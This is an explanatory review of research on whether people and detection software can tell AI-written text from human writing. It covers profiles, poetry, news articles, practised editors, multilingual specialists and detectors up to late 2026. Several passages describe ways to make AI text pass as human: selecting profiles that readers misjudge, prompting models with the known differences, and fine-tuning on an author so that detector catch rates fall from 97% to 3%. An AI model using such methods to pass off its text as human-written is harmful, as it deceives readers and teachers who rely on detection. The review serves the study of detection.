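Readers correctly took nonsense and repetition as signs of AI writing but gave them too little weight. They linked grammar, unusual word pairs and long words to the wrong kind of writer. They also took "I" and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, though these were no more common in human profiles than in AI ones. According to Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), Hancock compared the results with research on lying, which shows that people are bad at detecting deception because they trust by default.

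Untrained readers could notice useful cues. Jakesch and colleagues asked other crowdworkers to mark profiles as nonsensical or repetitive, without trying to identify the writer. A rule that called a profile AI-written if at least one in three of them had marked it was right only 58.8% of the time, but this was better than the 51.7% accuracy of readers who judged authorship directly.

Shared mistakes are also predictable, so someone can exploit them. The researchers trained software to predict which AI profiles readers would take for human, then showed the highest-scoring ones to new participants, who judged 65.7% of them human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles people had written. In an even mix, readers would flag 34.3% of the AI profiles and 48.3% of the human ones as AI, a gap of minus 14 points and an accuracy of 43%.

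### Poetry and accuracy below chance

Brown and colleagues had noted that scores could fall below 50% if a model's writing consistently impressed readers more than human writing did. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery obtained such scores with poetry in 2024. Their experiment, described in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024), used five lesser-known poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five, without selecting any to fool readers. Each participant read the ten poems for one named poet and judged which were real.

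Smithsonian Magazine reports that there were 1,634 participants, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) reports that their accuracy was 46.6%. Each participant judged ten poems, for a total of more than 16,000 judgements, which is too many for luck to explain a result 3.4 percentage points below chance. Readers called the AI poems human about seven percentage points more often than they did the human-written ones.

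Readers can score reliably below chance only if they notice a real difference and interpret it backwards. These readers would have scored 53.4% if they had reversed every answer. Porter and Machery, quoted by PsyPost, argue that non-experts found the AI poems simple and easy to follow, and mistook the complexity of human poems for a machine's incoherence. Participants complained more often that the human poems "didn't make sense". Most had little experience with poetry (90.4% read it a few times a year or less), but those with more experience did no better.

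Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objects to Porter and Machery's title, which calls the AI poems "indistinguishable" from human ones. Nearly all the AI poems had four-line stanzas with one of two rhyme schemes. He proposes classifying a poem as AI-written if it has that form or is a single couplet or a Shakespearean sonnet. This rule is right for about 88% of the AI poems and about 88% of the human ones. He devised it after seeing the poems, but it also correctly classified 85% of the 702 poems in a separate anthology as human. One of the supposed AI poems was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, which ChatGPT had copied.

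Davis thinks readers would have scored very high if they had first seen five examples of each kind. Nobody has tested this, and in Clark's study, showing readers examples raised accuracy by only about five points. But examples might help more with poetry, because rhyme and stanza form are much easier to point out than anything in GPT-3's prose.

### Tests in which readers did better

Readers did better than chance in at least one study from this period, *Fine-Tuning GPT-3 for Synthetic Danish News Generation* (Almasi and Schiønning, 2023). They identified the source of Danish news articles 58.1% of the time, even though the researchers had given GPT-3 extra training for the task. A BERT detector trained on such articles reached 92.7%.

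People did better still on answers to open-ended survey questions. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024), participants were right 76% of the time, while automatic detectors did no better than chance and tended to label everything as human-written. Longer answers were harder to judge, with the odds of a correct judgment falling by 6.1% for each extra word. Ippolito and colleagues had found the opposite with GPT-2.

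## Practised and unpractised readers, 2025 and 2026

Most readers who scored near chance at identifying GPT-3's writing had seen little or no machine-written text before. By 2025 some people worked with it every day, and researchers could test whether that helped them recognise it.

### Editors who work with AI text

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested readers on 300 English non-fiction articles. Half came from eight American publications, including the Associated Press and *National Geographic*. For each of these, a language model wrote an article of similar length from the same title and subtitle. The articles came in five batches of 60. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in two batches, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-pro in two. In two batches, the researchers also altered the AI text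 to look more human. Readers judged whether a person or an AI wrote each article, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and explained their decision in a paragraph. Nobody told them which answers were right.

Five people read the first batch of 60 articles. Four either did not use language models or did not use them for writing. These four flagged 56.7% of the AI articles and 51.7% of the human ones as AI-written, an accuracy of 52.5%, yet their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The fifth edited AI-written text every day and was right about 58 of the 60.

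Russell and colleagues then searched Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, for more people like the fifth reader. They found ten native English speakers who wrote or edited professionally, often used language models and had edited the models' output. These ten took a trial of five articles that at least three of the original readers had got wrong. Five passed with four or more correct answers and read the rest of the batch. Four of those five reached the required 90% on it, and they and the original editor became the study's "experts".

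The researchers had chosen four of the five for their scores on the first batch, which partly explains the group's average of 94.7% on it. The other four batches are a fairer test because they contained new articles. Six of the ten recruits did not qualify, so working with AI text every day does not guarantee skill at spotting it, although the five trial articles were unusually hard.

The table gives each practised reader's results over all 300 articles.

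| Reader | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 78.7% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 95.7% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 96.0% |
| Majority of the five | 99.3% | 0% | 99.7% |

Reader 3 caught 93% of the AI articles in the first three batches, but only five of the 30 that o1-pro wrote in the fourth batch and none of those in the fifth. This reader took informal language as a sign of a human writer, and o1-pro wrote more informally than the earlier models. The other four readers kept the majority vote accurate, and it was wrong on one of 300 articles.

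### What a vote adds

A majority of five is right whenever at least three of its members are. If each reader is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

The three terms are the chances that all five, exactly four and exactly three readers are right. If each reader is right 90% of the time, the sum is 0.590 + 0.328 + 0.073, so the majority vote is right about 99% of the time. If each reader is right 55% of the time, which is close to guessing, the sum is 0.050 + 0.206 + 0.337, so voting raises accuracy only to about 59%.

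The five practised readers averaged 91%, so the formula predicts that their majority vote would be wrong on two or three of the 300 articles. It was wrong on one. Their errors may have been nearly independent because they looked for different things. For example, one concentrated on the flow of an article and another on whether its quotations sounded natural. A vote can't correct a mistake that most readers share, such as relying on the misleading cues that Jakesch and colleagues found.

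### What practised readers notice

The practised readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations. They knew particular words that the models overused, such as "crucial", "vibrant" and "testament". The unpractised readers suspected any fancy word and took a neutral tone as a sign of a machine. They also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, but the human articles contained more small errors.

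Practised readers mentioned sentence structure in 36% of their explanations, often because a writer kept listing exactly three items. They also noticed a lack of surprise or humour, and quoted experts who all sounded like the article itself. One reader watched for names, and Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones.

These cues can also mislead readers. Human writers use "crucial" too, and practised readers mentioned vocabulary in 31% of their explanations for wrongly flagging a human article. Reader 2, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, wrongly flagged none of the human articles in the GPT-4o batch but 30% of those in the Claude batch that followed.

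### Specialists in nine languages

A larger study, *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), also found high accuracy among people who knew language models well. Its 19 annotators averaged 87.6% on 16 datasets in nine languages. They were six final-year undergraduates who had spent a year or two researching the detection of machine text, three master's students, six doctoral students and four postdoctoral researchers. All worked on language technology and judged texts in their native language. The researchers left out ordinary readers because they wanted to find the upper limit of human ability.

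The task was easier than the one Russell and colleagues set, because in 17 of the 21 tests the annotator saw a human text and a machine text side by side and had to say which was human. Under the standard psychological model of such choices, someone who judges 87.6% of pairs correctly would judge roughly 79% of texts correctly when seeing them one at a time. Sixteen of the 21 tests had only one annotator each, so a low or high score may reflect that person as much as the language or the kind of text.

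Scores ranged from 100% on Russian news to about 50% on Arabic dialect tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. Wang and colleagues suggest that tweets give readers too little evidence and that models imitate Wikipedia well because they were trained on so much of it. Elsewhere the annotators noticed that human writers included more names, figures and places, and that machine text often lacked the cultural details a native speaker would expect.

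### Where readers still guess

Loth and colleagues had 1,054 news readers rate texts from 0 (certainly machine) to 1 (certainly human). The average ratings for the six models, which included GPT-4o and three small open models, all fell between 0.44 and 0.55. This is good evidence that the readers could not reliably recognise AI articles. It is much weaker evidence about how they saw human writing, because models had written about 98% of the texts and only about 50 of the 2,318 judgements were of human ones. The paper also reports a minimum of five judgements per participant, which would require more than 5,000 in all, not 2,318.

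Participants who said they knew a lot about fake news were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.35. But when nearly every text is AI-written, anyone who is more suspicious will score better. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, analysed 504 participants from the same online platform and found that those more familiar with fake news were more suspicious but hardly more accurate. Overall, participants correctly identified 58.4% of the AI texts.

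Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University (2026) tested whether people could tell short stories written by a person from those written by ChatGPT. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, each participant read one of each on the same theme and tried to pick the human one. Accuracy was about 40% in one experiment and 52% in another. People with more experience with AI did better, but people more familiar with fiction did not.

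A score of 40% suggests that readers noticed a difference but interpreted it backwards, as Porter and Machery's poetry readers did. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) describes a separate task with 1,682 participants, in which readers liked the AI stories more, especially when they believed a person had written them. A reader who assumes that a person wrote the better story would then be wrong more often than not.

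Professional knowledge of a subject seems to help as little as familiarity with fiction does. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, in many of which professionals judged the kind of document they read at work. Experienced oral surgeons correctly classified 54% of research manuscripts, and members of a medical school's admissions committee correctly classified 56% of personal statements. University lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. Instructors of English who judged translations into Arabic recognised machine translations only 28% of the time.

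Ramos found that only two of the review's 24 estimates for text were clearly above 50%. This count makes readers look worse than they were, because he based the margins of error on the number of readers and ignored how many texts each one judged. By that method, two readers who made no mistakes would have a margin from 34% to 100%, and no study with fewer than four readers could count as better than chance. Two of the studies had only two readers each and found very high accuracy. In one, staff who assess applicants to a physical therapy course correctly judged 97% and 99% of personal statements. Near-chance results are still common in the larger studies, but the review doesn't show that professionals almost always fail.

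### When nobody mentions AI

All of these readers knew they were looking for AI text. Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar (2026) studied what happens when people have no such warning. They showed AI-written personal messages, such as an emailed apology, to more than 1,300 Americans aged 18 to 84. They told some participants nothing about the source, and told others that a person had written the message, that AI had, or that it could be either.

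Molnar, a psychologist, writes in an article for the University of Michigan that most people, including those who used AI for their own writing, did not consider that a message might be AI-generated. People who knew that AI had written a message thought less of its sender. He told PsyPost that the idea for the study came from talking to people outside universities, where instructors now check for AI as part of their job.

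The respondents in the Cornell surveys of 2019 had not thought of a machine author either. By 2026 many people had used the technology, but most of them still did not consider the possibility. Practice at spotting AI text helps little if nothing prompts the reader to look for it. A small experiment in Ramos's review, with 21 women, suggests that a warning can make a large difference. Participants who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not.

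Some readers do suspect AI writing without being asked about it. Dibia found Amazon reviewers who accused books about AI of being AI-generated, but could not establish whether they were right.

### Why the results differ

Experience of writing with AI is the best-supported explanation. In the study by Russell and colleagues, practised readers scored 94.7% and unpractised readers scored 52.5% on the same 60 articles. The unpractised group included a professional writer, a copywriter and someone who used language models every day for work in finance. Neither writing for a living nor using AI was enough for these people, so the useful experience may be working closely on AI-written prose. The comparison can't establish this, because it had only nine readers and some were chosen for their scores. Sears and Weisberg's result, from far more participants, is consistent with the explanation, but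 it is a correlation, and people who use AI a lot may differ in other ways.

Feedback may be the reason experience helps. Someone who edits ChatGPT's drafts always knows that ChatGPT wrote them, and so sees many labelled examples. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports a direct test of this with 254 Czech speakers, who had to say which text in a pair was written by a human. Some participants saw the right answer after each pair, while a control group saw the answers only at the end. Those who got immediate feedback learned to tell the texts apart. Those who didn't made the most errors when they felt most confident.

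That result conflicts with earlier studies, in which examples helped Clark's readers only a little and feedback did not help Jakesch's at all. Training may have worked better this time because chat models have a more consistent style than GPT-3 had, which gives readers more to learn. The Czech participants also compared texts side by side, which may have helped, and nobody has separated the two explanations.

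Very short texts are harder to judge. The articles in the study by Russell and colleagues averaged 650 to 800 words, long enough for writing habits to recur, while Wang's annotator had only a tweet to read. But the oral surgeons in Ramos's review read manuscripts of about 2,500 words and still did little better than chance, so a long text does not help a reader who doesn't know what to look for.

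Genre affects even specialists, as the gap between news and Wikipedia shows. It can also give readers cues that have little to do with AI. Russell's four unpractised readers caught 62.5% of AI stories when the human ones came from Reddit, where people write "u" for "you" and type in capitals, which the models had not been told to do.

Accuracy also depends on how researchers produce the AI text. Russell mostly gave the models a simple request and did not select the most convincing results, whereas Jakesch and colleagues lowered accuracy to 43% by selecting profiles that seemed human. When Wang and colleagues explained the differences between human and machine writing in their prompts, the new texts partly or fully closed the gap in more than half the cases. High scores on plainly prompted text therefore overstate how well the same readers would do against someone trying to fool them.

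The age of the models explains little of the difference in results. Loth's participants failed on text from 2023 and 2024 models, some of them small, while practised readers succeeded on text from models at least as capable. An Italian annotator in Wang's study was right about every GPT-4o news article but only 88% of those by a much smaller Italian model. Russell's readers did find newer models harder, and their confidence fell when they reached o1-pro, but four of the five remained accurate.

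No published experiment seems to have tested human readers on models released since July 2026. The one possible exception is a study of fiction discussed in Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026), a programme of 2 December. Its summary suggests that people are not particularly good at telling the difference, but does not name the study or the models. The evidence on practised readers comes from models that are now about two years old.

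### Whether the cues will last

Vocabulary, the cue that practised readers used most, was already becoming less useful during Russell's study. When they correctly identified AI articles, they mentioned it in about 70% of their explanations for GPT-4o but 57% for o1-pro. They compensated by paying more attention to other cues, including signs that a person had written the text. Readers who keep working with new models can adjust in this way, but a fixed list of suspicious words will go out of date.

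Training a model further on a single writer's work can remove many of the cues at once. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked graduates of leading American writing programmes and three chat models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. The graduates then compared passages other than their own, without knowing who had written them. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the graduates judged the AI passage better written in roughly a quarter of comparisons. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on one author's complete works, the graduates judged its passage better written in 58% of comparisons. College-educated general readers preferred the AI passages both times, and by a wider margin after the training.

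Chakrabarty and colleagues asked about quality and style rather than authorship, so this is indirect evidence on detection. But before the models' extra training, the more confidently the commercial detector Pangram classified a passage as AI, the less likely the graduates were to choose it, partly because such passages contained more clichés. After the training, that relationship largely disappeared, and the share of AI passages that Pangram caught fell from 97% to 3%. The habits that expert readers disliked and software detected seem to belong to the models' default style, and there is no reason to think they are permanent.

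Imitation without extra training has a smaller effect. In June 2026, Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors but no human readers. The detectors caught almost all text from plain requests but missed 10% to 18% of passages in which newer models imitated a particular author. Scientific writing was the hardest to catch and fiction the easiest.

### Automatic detectors in late 2026

Detection software already beat briefed students in 2019, but each detector had been trained on one kind of machine text. General-purpose chat models can now detect AI text with a simple prompt. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text* that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English, or 0.01%. The latest version of Pangram also caught 97% and flagged none of the human texts. One author works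 for Pangram's maker and another for Google DeepMind.

Russell's panel of five caught a similar share of AI articles, 99.3%, and also flagged no human articles. But it judged only 150 human articles, so its true false positive rate could be as high as 2%. Individually, the practised readers wrongly flagged 5.6% of human articles on average. For a teacher who reads essays alone, the gap between that rate and the software's matters more than the share of AI text caught. The comparison is indirect, since the people and the software judged different texts.

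Software does less well when a person supplies the ideas and a model writes or polishes the prose. On a smaller sample of such texts, Gemini 4 Carbon detected the AI prose 79% of the time. It flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human, though Desai and colleagues point out that some of those may have been AI-written.

The low false positive rates apply to English. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that one widely available free detector flagged 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh and rated human text as more machine-like than machine text. In Wang and colleagues' study, the two native speakers who judged Kazakh picked out the human text in 79.7% of pairs of Wikipedia articles.
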